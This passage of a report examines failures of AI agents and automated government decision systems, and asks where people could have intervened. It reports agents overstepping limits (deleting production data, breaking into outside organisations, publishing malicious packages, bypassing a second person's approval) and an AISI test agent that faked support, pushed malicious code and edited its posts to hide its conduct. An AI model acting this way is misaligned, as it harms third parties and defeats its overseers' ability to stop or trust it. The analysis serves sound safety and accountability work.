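The two companies could replace credentials, and OpenAI could rebuild its affected computers. The exposure of private data was harder to reverse, because agents had placed some of it in public repositories, where others could have copied it. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

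OpenAI accepted responsibility in general terms, writing that the incident "should never have occurred" and that it had passed on early warnings poorly. It asked the outside researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so their review did not cover the warnings from May and June.

### The Anthropic and AI Security Institute disclosures

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had also attacked real organisations during hacking tests. It had set up the tests incorrectly, which a legal commentary on Mondaq describes as a configuration error. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that three models had broken into three organisations in tests dating back to April. One model also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

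Anthropic acknowledged its part by disclosing the error, but it did so more than three months after the first of these tests. Whoever set up the tests could have prevented the intrusions by checking what the models could reach. Other people had little chance to intervene, since the organisations did not know a test was taking place.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on 4 August. Its staff had given agents internet access and switched off the model providers' protections against hacking to measure the agents' full ability. No agent escaped from its sandbox, but one caused problems with the access it had.

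According to Mondaq, a software agent researched a maintainer of an open-source software project. It created fake accounts to make its proposed code change seem to have independent support, and it tried to get real people, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. After a human reviewer challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier public posts to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity.

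The reviewer's challenge was a public sign of trouble from someone outside the test. Before publishing its findings, AISI told GitHub, where much of this took place. GitHub suspended the agent's account, and the two organisations worked to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the people affected. They could not undo the deception. Because the agent had altered its own posts, investigators also needed records that it could not edit.

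AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs. This is not a failure rate for any product, because AISI had removed safeguards that customers' versions have and chosen tasks that call for hacking. Some of the actions must have occurred in the same run, so they are not 19 independent failures.

In OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face incident, a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. These results are preliminary, come from the company that sells the product, and cover only one kind of behaviour. Agents in ordinary commercial products can still cause harm, as Crane's did when it deleted his data.

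### Mistakes, unfollowed instructions and admitted breaches

All these agents went beyond what people wanted, but they did so in different ways, and the remedies differ too.

Going by its own explanation, the PocketOS agent seems to have mistakenly believed that the volume belonged only to the test copy. A stricter instruction might not have helped, because an agent can break a rule about live data without realising that the data is live. A narrower key would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent believed. But the agent also broke a rule against destructive actions, so the mistake was not its only failure.

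In the Replit and OpenClaw cases, the agent did not follow a direct instruction. Yue's instruction had probably disappeared from the text the agent was working with. Replit's agent later wrote that it had acted "during an active code and action freeze". The freeze instruction may still have been in the text it was working with when it deleted the data, or the agent may have mentioned the freeze only because of Lemkin's complaint. In both cases the user had no way to make the software enforce the instruction.

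One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that they were attacking a third party and were "potentially outside intended scope". Another reasoned that its task was to exploit a test target, not Hugging Face, and paused. When a different agent posted "GO" on a shared board with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

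These messages are better evidence than the apologies in the other cases, because the agents wrote them before or during the attack, without being asked to explain themselves. They still do not prove that an agent understood its actions as a person would, and an agent's written reasoning can be misleading. The messages were also an opportunity to intervene. A monitor could have flagged them to someone with the power to stop the test, but OpenAI was not running one on that test.

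The AISI case is harder to classify. The agent edited old posts to look harmless, which resembles a deliberate cover-up, but AISI could not establish when, if ever, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic's models also appeared to reason about whether they were in a simulation. An agent that attacks a real company because it believes the company is part of the test has made a mistake, even if the attack is skilful. To classify the Kiro case, we would need to know what the engineer asked for and approved, which Amazon's statement leaves out.

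### Which controls were missing

| Case | Control that was missing or failed | When a person could first see trouble | What people could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A freeze enforced by the software; separate test data | After the deletion, apart from earlier misbehaviour | The deletion, by rollback |
| Kiro | Access limited to the task; a second person's approval | Unclear | The outage, after about 13 hours |
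| PocketOS | A key limited to its purpose; a delay before deletion | After the deletion | The deletion, once Railway had recovered the data |
| OpenClaw | Approval enforced outside the chat; a stop command the user knew | During the deletion | Unclear |
| Hugging Face | Isolation of the package service; monitoring; a clear rule for stopping a test | Late May, more than six weeks before the break-in | Access, by replacing credentials; not the exposure of private data |
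| Anthropic | A check of the test's configuration | Unclear | Unclear |
| AISI | Limits on contact with people outside the test | By the time a reviewer challenged the agent's code | Some of the accounts and posts; not the deception |

People could have put most of these controls in place before the agent started work, and they would still have needed them with a better model. Crane was using what he considered the best model for sale, and OpenAI's research model did so much damage partly because it was persistent and good at finding flaws. Wang and colleagues, who studied 695 incidents, similarly argue that what a person can stop or undo depends on the deployment configuration as well as the model.

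Approval prompts would not always have been enough. Lemkin and Yue each had an agent that was supposed to wait for their approval, and Kiro asks for authorisation by default. At PocketOS, the agent apparently acted as if it were removing a test volume, so a prompt might have described the deletion that way and a person might have approved it. The 48-hour delay protects the customer even then, because it does not depend on anyone understanding the request.

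## Automated decisions by public agencies: Robodebt, Dutch childcare benefits and Michigan

Public agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan harmed people through decisions they sent out in individual letters over several years. Their staff had plenty of time to intervene, unlike the staff of a company whose data an AI agent can destroy in seconds. But nobody properly checked the decisions before sending them, and for years people who appealed could at best get their own case corrected.

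Only the Dutch agency used machine learning. It trained a model on past applications for childcare benefits to predict which new ones contained errors. Australia's Robodebt used a fixed formula, and Michigan's MiDAS used fixed rules. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Simple systems are still useful for studying intervention, because an official could have worked out by hand, in advance, what they would do.

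### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and those who earned more received less. The government wanted to catch people who had reported too little, but its tax data gave earnings for the year, not for each fortnight.

The scheme's software dealt with this by averaging. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the agency asked the recipient for evidence that they had reported correctly. Recipients who couldn't provide any received a demand for repayment.

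Suppose Maya earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Her benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and under a simplified rule it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

The tax data shows A$26,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and treats Maya as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no job. With that income, her benefit would have been only A$50 a fortnight. The agency therefore claims it overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and asks her to repay A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

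Income averaging is reliable only when someone earns the same amount all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that this is unlikely for people who don't work standard full-time hours, and especially for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University, who wrote the article, had warned about the problem in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

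Before Robodebt, staff investigated such discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for payroll records. They reviewed about 20,000 files for each year, according to a passage from the Royal Commission's report quoted by Self-Employed Australia. Those reviews had probably found most of the overpayments. Robodebt removed the staff investigations and left recipients to find the evidence, sometimes for jobs they had held in 2010.

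This also reversed the burden of proof. A government that claims a debt normally has to show that the debt exists, but under Robodebt the recipient had to show that it did not. Some people had to pay a penalty as well, because officials assumed that anyone with an averaged debt had failed to report a change in income. The Royal Commission called this "an extraordinary assumption".

Jones's *Fearful and forceless* reports that the government unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, or about A$4,000 each. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Royal Commission.

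The government cancelled the debts and refunded what it had collected. It also settled a class action for A$112 million, but SBS reported in *Отчет Королевской комиссии по схеме Robodebt* that some victims received no compensation, including Nicole Hibberd-Smith, a widow who had borrowed money to repay a debt of A$3,000. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million after lawyers used evidence from the Royal Commission to reopen the case.

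### The warnings about Robodebt

The Department of Human Services designed and ran the Robodebt scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Social Services lawyers advise that averaging may not comply with the law | Human Services keeps averaging in its plan |
| February 2015 | A brief tells the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan may need new legislation | He authorises further work on it |
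| Late 2016 | Critics say that the debts are inaccurate and possibly unlawful | Human Services pauses the scheme in January 2017, changes some procedures and resumes |
| 2018 | The head of Human Services raises doubts about legality with the department's chief lawyer | The scheme continues |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that aspects of averaging do not comply with the law | The government stops basing debts on averaging alone in November |

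Morrison could have stopped the plan in February 2015, before it had created any debts. Cabinet ministers could also have stopped it in March, but the paper they approved did not mention averaging or the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the paper. The Royal Commission criticised Morrison for not asking why the plan no longer mentioned a need for new legislation.

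The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had another chance to intervene in early 2017. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, left the 2014 legal advice out of the response to the Ombudsman's first request, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026). The Royal Commission found that when the department later handed over the advice, it falsely claimed that the lawyers had considered a different proposal. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it continued for more than two years after that.

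The Ombudsman might have reached the same conclusion even if officials had answered honestly, since they had obtained new and more favourable legal advice by then. But the Royal Commission found that this advice was wrong and that someone had pressured the lawyer who wrote it. An overseer who relies on the agency for documents can easily approve the agency's version of events.

### Consequences for the Robodebt officials

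The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It referred Morrison and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter, but the NACC decided in June 2024 not to investigate. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* quotes the NACC's explanation that an investigation "would not add value in the public interest".

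More than 1,200 people complained. Sorensen recounts in *Mistake or misconduct?* that the commission's inspector found that its head, Paul Brereton, had engaged in misconduct by staying involved despite a close association with one of the six. The commission reconsidered and opened an investigation in April 2025 under a deputy commissioner.

In March 2026 it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not. It did not refer either of them for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made and the remaining evidence was too weak. Investigators had obtained those admissions with the same powers that helped them establish what officials had done.

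The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated whether six people had acted corruptly, and its result clears Morrison of corruption. Morrison (2026) said in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the result cleared him of misleading Cabinet, but a minister can fail to act on a warning without being corrupt.

The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct. Agency heads could fine, reprimand or demote those who still worked for the government.

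### The Dutch risk model and the childcare benefits

Dutch parents who pay for childcare can receive a benefit from the tax authority that covers much of the cost. From 2013, the authority's benefits office used a machine-learning model to give each new application a risk score between 0 and 1, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Developers trained the model on applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect.

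The model used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as an input. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in July 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Non-citizens who live legally in the Netherlands can be entitled to the benefit, so the office did not need to treat citizenship as a sign of risk. The regulator also found that the office had kept records of the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, and had used nationality when looking for organised fraud. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

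Formally, an official reviewed every case the model selected, but *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reported that the official was not told why the model had given an application a high score. The reason might have been something in the application that needed checking, or it might have been the applicant's citizenship. Without knowing which, the official could check the invoices but could not tell that the model was selecting the wrong people. A high score may also make a reviewer more suspicious, which is an example of automation bias.

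The consequences were often far out of proportion to the error. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000, but the parents can prove they paid only €1,500 of their €2,000 share. They would have to repay about €420 if the office reduced the benefit in proportion to the costs they could prove, but under its all-or-nothing approach they had to repay the full €10,000. The office also refused many parents an affordable payment plan because it considered them deliberate or grossly negligent offenders.

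The model was only partly to blame. The office was already recovering whole benefits before 2013. It also targeted many families without using the model, because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud. The model affected who came under suspicion, but even with an accurate and fair model, some families would have faced an office that could ruin them over a small mistake.

Managers at the benefits office had a clear warning by March 2017 at the latest, when Sandra Palmen, one of its legal advisers, wrote in a memo that the office had wronged families connected with one childminding agency and should compensate them. The managers did not follow her advice, which they may have found easier to dismiss because the highest administrative court still accepted all-or-nothing recovery. The memo did not become public until 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman publicly called for compensation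 for the 232 families in the same case, but this did not bring quick results either.

In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised the tax authority and ministers, as well as parliament for passing the strict law and the administrative courts for upholding its harsh application. The government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, so responsibility remained spread across several institutions.

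### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages employers reported and the benefits people had claimed, and sent a questionnaire to each claimant whose records showed one. A claimant who did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, received an automatic finding of intentional fraud.

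People who replied could still be found to have committed fraud, because some multiple-choice answers produced that finding even if the person had said the error was unintentional. MiDAS had no way of assessing intent. After a fraud finding, MiDAS demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could seize tax refunds if the person did not pay. The agency could also take money from their wages.

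Patti Jo Cahoo last received benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 an agency examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she did not answer. A year later, the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, since she was no longer claiming benefits, but people ignore emails for many reasons besides fraud.

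The agency also used a version of Robodebt's averaging. Its consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended spreading a person's earnings across a period if neither the employer nor the claimant provided reliable figures. If someone worked for the first half of a quarter and was unemployed for the second, this could make it look as if they had been earning while on benefits.

### What Michigan's review of errors can show

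Michigan later reviewed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports separate results for cases that the computer decided alone and cases that involved an investigator.

| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
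| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed about 70% of the fraud findings. News reports often give an error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier, partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that officials had by then examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965.

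Human involvement may have cut the error rate by almost half, but the figures do not establish this because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. If MiDAS sent them cases with stronger evidence, fewer of those findings would have been wrong anyway. If it sent them the hardest cases, the investigators may have reduced the error rate by more than that.

Staff who decided cases also had little room to use their own judgement. The district court found that they used the same "logic trees" as the computer, which required a finding of fraud when someone did not return the questionnaire.

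Even the division into two groups is uncertain. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the system's records marked the decisions "batch", the label for an automatic step, and showed several steps within seconds of one another between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

A reversal also does not mean that the person had received the right amount of money. The agency, assessing its own work, said that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. A person who made an honest mistake might have to repay the benefits but should not have faced the fraud penalty.

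The reasons for the reversals are more informative than the comparison between the two rates. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the reasons for the cases with staff involvement that it had reviewed by then (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. In another 15%, reviewers got new information by contacting the claimant, and in 7.5% the agency had not considered relevant information it received after its decision.

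Contacting claimants before deciding would probably have prevented many errors. But most of the reversed findings came from an averaging policy, and an extra investigator following that policy would probably have repeated the mistake. Someone needed to check the policy itself, for example by applying it to a few people whose weekly wages the agency already knew.

### Who could have stopped MiDAS

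While the agency was still designing MiDAS, CSG recommended that the system only propose decisions, which an examiner would then review. The agency instead let it decide cases alone. CSG also gave less cautious advice. It wanted a manager to approve any decision that differed from the computer's, and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, later testified that he had advised the director against the rules for finding fraud and that his recommendations "went unheeded". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan could not establish whether he had warned Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director in April 2014, or her predecessor, or both. Either director could have ordered a change. Moffet-Massey said she had not known of any problems with the system.

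She switched off the automatic decisions in August 2015, after staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. In September a federal labour official wrote to her that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud determinations. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The US Department of Labor formally found a violation in November.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The state also agreed to a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, which a court approved in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The review had covered fraud allegations against 49,910 people, but the Michigan Supreme Court limited the lawsuit to those from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State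 of Michigan, 2022, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*).

In a separate federal lawsuit, plaintiffs sought to hold Moffet-Massey and Geskey personally liable. An appeals court ruled in favour of the two officials in 2023 because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures in their cases violated clearly established law (Sutton, 2023, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). The officials did not have to pay damages, but the court did not find that MiDAS had worked well.

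### Appeal as an intervention point

An appeal is often the last chance to prevent harm from a wrong decision. In Michigan, many people missed the 30-day deadline to appeal because the agency failed to notify them properly and they learned of the accusation too late. The agency also did not mention in its notices that people could appeal late if they had a good reason.

About 7% (4,955) of the roughly 67,700 fraud cases in the state's figures had ended in an appeal. State auditors found that appeals upheld the fraud finding only 8% of the time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the appeal results can't give the error rate for everyone. But an agency that loses so many appeals has good reason to suspend the system while it finds out why.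 By April 2015 the appeals backlog had exceeded 26,000 cases, FOX 17 reported in *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

Australian recipients could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that numerous first-level tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme was running. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and they did not bind officials in other cases. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the government chose not to appeal, so it could cancel one person's debt and continue to average everyone else's income.

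The government could also avoid a court ruling on whether averaging was lawful. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero before a judge could decide. Her lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid also represented Deanna Amato, and in November the government conceded in Amato's case that the debt was unlawful.

In the Netherlands, parents did get rulings from the highest administrative court, but for years it agreed with the benefits office that the law required all-or-nothing recovery. In October 2019 the court changed its position and held that the office could take the size of the error into account. That decision changed the rule for every family, including those who had never appealed.

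## How to find the point where a person could have intervened

Many Dutch parents could see that the benefits office was treating them unfairly, but they had no power to change its rule. An investigator looking for an intervention point therefore has to check several things about each person involved, including whether they could see the problem and whether they had the power to stop it.

### Four questions

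She can start from the timeline and the control structure, and list the moments when someone acted, or could have acted, in a way that affected the outcome. For each moment she asks:

1. Could the person see the problem with the information they had at the time?
2. Did they have enough time to act?
3. Did they have the authority to act, and a working way to do it?
4. Could anyone still undo the effect?

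If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the person could not have intervened at that point. If only the fourth answer is no, they could have limited the harm but not reversed what had already happened. The questions apply to slow failures as well as fast ones.

| Person and moment | See the problem? | Enough time? | Authority and means? | Effect still reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
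| Scott Morrison, February 2015 | Partly; a brief warned that Robodebt might need new legislation | Yes | Yes | Yes; no debts existed yet |
| A Michigan claimant accused of fraud | Often only after the deadline to appeal | Often not | An appeal, in her own case only | Largely, by a refund |
| Summer Yue, watching OpenClaw delete her emails | Yes | Yes, for the later emails | Not from her phone; yes at her computer | Apparently not |
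| OpenAI's on-call staff, 27 June 2026 | Partly; they knew about the message board, but perhaps not the earlier warnings | Yes, two weeks | They could recommend stopping the test | Yes; no agent had broken into Hugging Face yet |

Wang and colleagues similarly describe failures by what a person could know, see, stop and undo. It helps to ask separately whether the person had time to intervene and whether they had the means, because the two problems need different remedies. The Michigan claimant needed a notice that reached her before the deadline, and Yue needed a stop command that worked.

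Sometimes the evidence is not enough to answer a question, and the investigator should write "unknown" instead of guessing. For example, Amazon has not explained whether the engineer who ran Kiro saw its plan. If the answer to all four questions is yes, a person could have changed the outcome. Whether they should have, and so whether they were at fault, depends on their duties and on how clear the signs were at the time.

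### The timing condition

An investigator can often settle the second question with arithmetic. Intervention is possible only if:

**intervention window > time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to respond**

The window ends at the last moment when the action could take effect and still prevent the harm. People easily forget the system's response time. A car's brakes need a moment to reach full force, and a program may finish its current step before responding to a stop command.

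The table applies the condition to the Uber crash in Tempe and the deletion of PocketOS's database.

| | Tempe, attentive operator | PocketOS, as it happened | PocketOS, with a 48-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention window | 2.8 seconds | 9 seconds at most | 48 hours |
| Notice, decide and act | 1.5 seconds (assumed) | 11 seconds (assumed) | 10 minutes (Crane's account) |
| System's response | 0.3 seconds (assumed) | 1 second (assumed) | 1 minute (assumed) |
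| Total time needed | 1.8 seconds | 12 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Condition met? | Yes | No | Yes |

The Tempe window comes from the NTSB's figures. An attentive operator could have seen Herzberg when the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. The car needed about 68 feet to stop under full braking, so the operator had to brake fully by about 1.1 seconds before impact. That left 2.8 seconds to react, enough to stop in time even if the operator was half a second slower than assumed.

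Vasquez had taken three seconds to respond to a warning earlier in the drive. An operator that slow would have reacted too late to avoid the crash, but by a rough calculation the car would have hit Herzberg at just under 30 mph instead of 39. An intervention too late to prevent a harm can still reduce it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact, METRO Magazine reported.

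Vasquez looked up about one second before impact, just too late to intervene. A warning when the software identified the emergency would have given her about a tenth of a second to act. A warning when it first detected Herzberg would have given her 4.5 seconds, but the software had classified Herzberg as a vehicle and did not predict a collision. To warn Vasquez that early, Uber would have had to sound an alert for many objects that the software did not predict the car would hit, and operators would probably have learned to ignore the alerts.

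At PocketOS, whether someone could have intervened depends more on the assumed figures. A programmer who happened to be reading the agent's output might have reacted in less than nine seconds. But the window was probably shorter than that, because Railway carried out the request as soon as it arrived, and stopping the agent after that would not have stopped the deletion.

Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reported that Crane wrote he had notified Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. With a 48-hour delay before deletion, that would have been easily early enough. But two days is not always enough. The agent deleted the data on a Friday, so the delay would have ended on Sunday, and a company closed until Monday could have noticed too late. PocketOS's customers were renting out cars on Saturday and would have noticed.

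### When the window is too short

If a person cannot act in the time available, telling them to be more alert won't help. Regulators of dangerous industries require plant designers to deal with this problem in advance. *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, covers faults that develop quickly. The plant's safety system must be able to handle such a fault for a period without help from operators. If operators have to act later, the company must show that they will have time to detect the fault, diagnose it, plan a response and complete it.

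Britain's Health and Safety Executive similarly advises companies, in *Why is alarm management an issue?*, to set alarms early enough for operators to respond before conditions get worse. A former inspector at the agency goes further in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* and argues that protection against major accidents must not depend on a person's response to an alarm at all.

An investigator can find the earlier intervention points by working backwards from the harm and asking the same four questions. At PocketOS, the candidates look like this:

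| Person and moment, latest first | See the problem? | Enough time? | Authority and means? | Effect still reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane, after the deletion | Yes | Yes, to ask for help | No; he depended on Railway | Yes, but only by Railway |
| Crane, while the command ran | Only if he was watching | No | He could stop the agent, but not Railway's deletion | Only by Railway |
| Crane, when he created the key | Not easily; Railway's process did not make its powers obvious | Yes | Yes, by choosing a narrower key | Yes; nothing had happened yet |
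| Railway's engineers, when they designed deletion by program | Yes; their website already protected people from mistaken deletions | Yes | Yes | Yes; nothing had happened yet |

Only Railway's engineers have a clear yes in every column, but that doesn't make their original choice foolish. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated scripts had always relied on the system to carry out valid commands immediately, and those scripts did only what a programmer had written. An agent, however, can decide that deleting something would be helpful. Railway's engineers could foresee mistaken deletions, but they may not have expected an agent's decision to cause one.

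Railway has since added the delay, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway was also reassessing its key permissions. Abdelwahab summarises the company's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The delay gives a person more time to intervene. With a narrower key, the agent cannot delete the data, so nobody needs to intervene.

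In Tempe, an operator had enough time to intervene only if they were paying attention, and Uber knew that some of its operators used their phones. The better points to intervene were therefore the decisions about braking, the second operator and the unwatched recordings. Uber's managers had months to reconsider those decisions.

An investigator could work backwards indefinitely. The first question gives her a sensible place to stop, because a person who could not have seen the danger could not have intervened to prevent it. Tempe's brick path is close to that stopping point, since nobody had recorded a pedestrian injury on that stretch of road in ten years.

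### What 695 incidents show about lost chances to intervene

Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in a much larger set of failures. They searched the 3,754 records in AIAAIC and AIID for incidents involving any of 98 agent products they had listed, incidents the databases had tagged "agentic", and incidents with "agent" or "bot" in the title.

After removing duplicates, the researchers had 950 candidates. They checked each against the linked news reports and excluded 255. Of these, 135 did not involve a deployed agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 involved harm that did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it, such as a dispute over training data. The researchers defined agents broadly, so the remaining 695 cases involve chatbots and voice assistants as well as coding agents.

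They then sorted the incidents by what had gone wrong between the person and the agent. Two researchers described the failures in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouped similar descriptions, and revised the groups with their colleagues over more than sixteen rounds. They ended up with 12 failure modes in three stages, which they adapted from published guidelines on human-AI interaction. They also recorded whether the agent had low autonomy, meaning the user was involved in each of its contributions, or high autonomy, meaning it worked by itself between the times the user was involved.

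To test the categories, the two researchers independently coded the same 139 incidents. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes and was 0.95 for autonomy. These scores are high, but both coders had helped create the categories, so outsiders might apply them less consistently.

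| Stage | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | User doesn't know that it is an AI, or what its role is | 63 | 25 | 88 |
| | User can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 | 224 |
| | User can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| | User can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| | Agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 170 | 91 | 261 |
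| When something is wrong | Nobody notices the failure before it has further effects | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| | No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| | No effective repair | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Over time | Agent's behaviour drifts from its role | 43 | 13 | 56 |
| | Agent uses its authority for new purposes | 16 | 28 | 44 |
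| | User becomes emotionally or cognitively dependent | 49 | 5 | 54 |

The totals add up to more than 695 because one incident can involve several failures. The four modes in the middle stage closely match the four questions.

**Seeing the problem.** In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the failure before it affected later actions or other people. An agent made by the software company Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went into use with this flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. A stop button would not have helped, because nobody knew about the flaw.

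**Having time.** In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to act before it took effect. Agents with high autonomy were involved in 54 of these (90%), but in only 35% of all incidents in the collection. One of the six incidents with low autonomy was an Apple news notification that announced a darts champion before the final was played. Readers saw the error only after the notification reached them.

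**A person could have intervened only if they had the means to do so.** In 42 incidents, someone tried and failed to stop the agent or transfer the task to a person. An Australian telecommunications company's software kept sending technicians on unnecessary visits while staff were trying to stop it. Stopping the software did not recall the technicians it had already sent.

**Undoing the effect.** Another 42 incidents had no effective repair. While clearing a project's temporary folder, Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. A different agent, exploring a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore her place. She had no connection with the agent or its user, so no control on the user's screen would have helped her.

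The counts come from publicly reported incidents, so they leave out failures that nobody ever notices. Wang and colleagues warn against reading the counts as rates. These numbers therefore don't show that undetected failures are more than twice as common as failures with no time to intervene.

### Why the deployment configuration matters

All 12 failure modes appeared at both levels of autonomy, but they took different forms when the agent did more by itself. Wang and colleagues therefore stress the deployment configuration as well as the model. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If OpenAI had allowed the agent only to search and report, it could have misunderstood him in the same way, but he would have received a list and could have decided not to buy.

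A company that responds to a failure only by installing a better model may still leave people too little time to intervene or no way to undo the agent's actions. A new checkpoint may also fail if the agent skips it or if it doesn't cover the operation that matters. At AWS, the checkpoint was a second person's approval, and Kiro bypassed it by inheriting the engineer's access.

The study supports the finding with examples rather than an experiment. Wang and colleagues propose a better test, in which researchers keep the model and task fixed, vary the configuration, and check whether a user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure. OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face attack came close to this, but they measured the model's behaviour rather than what a user could have done.

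### When people approve every step but not the result

Even with a checkpoint before every operation, a person can miss harm that comes from a combination of operations, as an invented example shows.

A small publisher asks an agent to reduce its storage bill, and a manager approves each operation. The agent proposes keeping daily backups for seven days instead of ninety, and the manager agrees because the company also has monthly copies. Thirty approvals later, the agent proposes deleting the monthly copies, and the manager agrees because the company has daily backups. Two weeks later, an editor discovers that a software fault damaged a manuscript ten days ago, and every remaining backup contains the damaged version.

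Either change would have been fairly safe on its own. The manager justified each approval with a safeguard that the other approval removed, and nobody asked him whether the company could do without both safeguards. Huang describes this gap between approved operations and their outcome.

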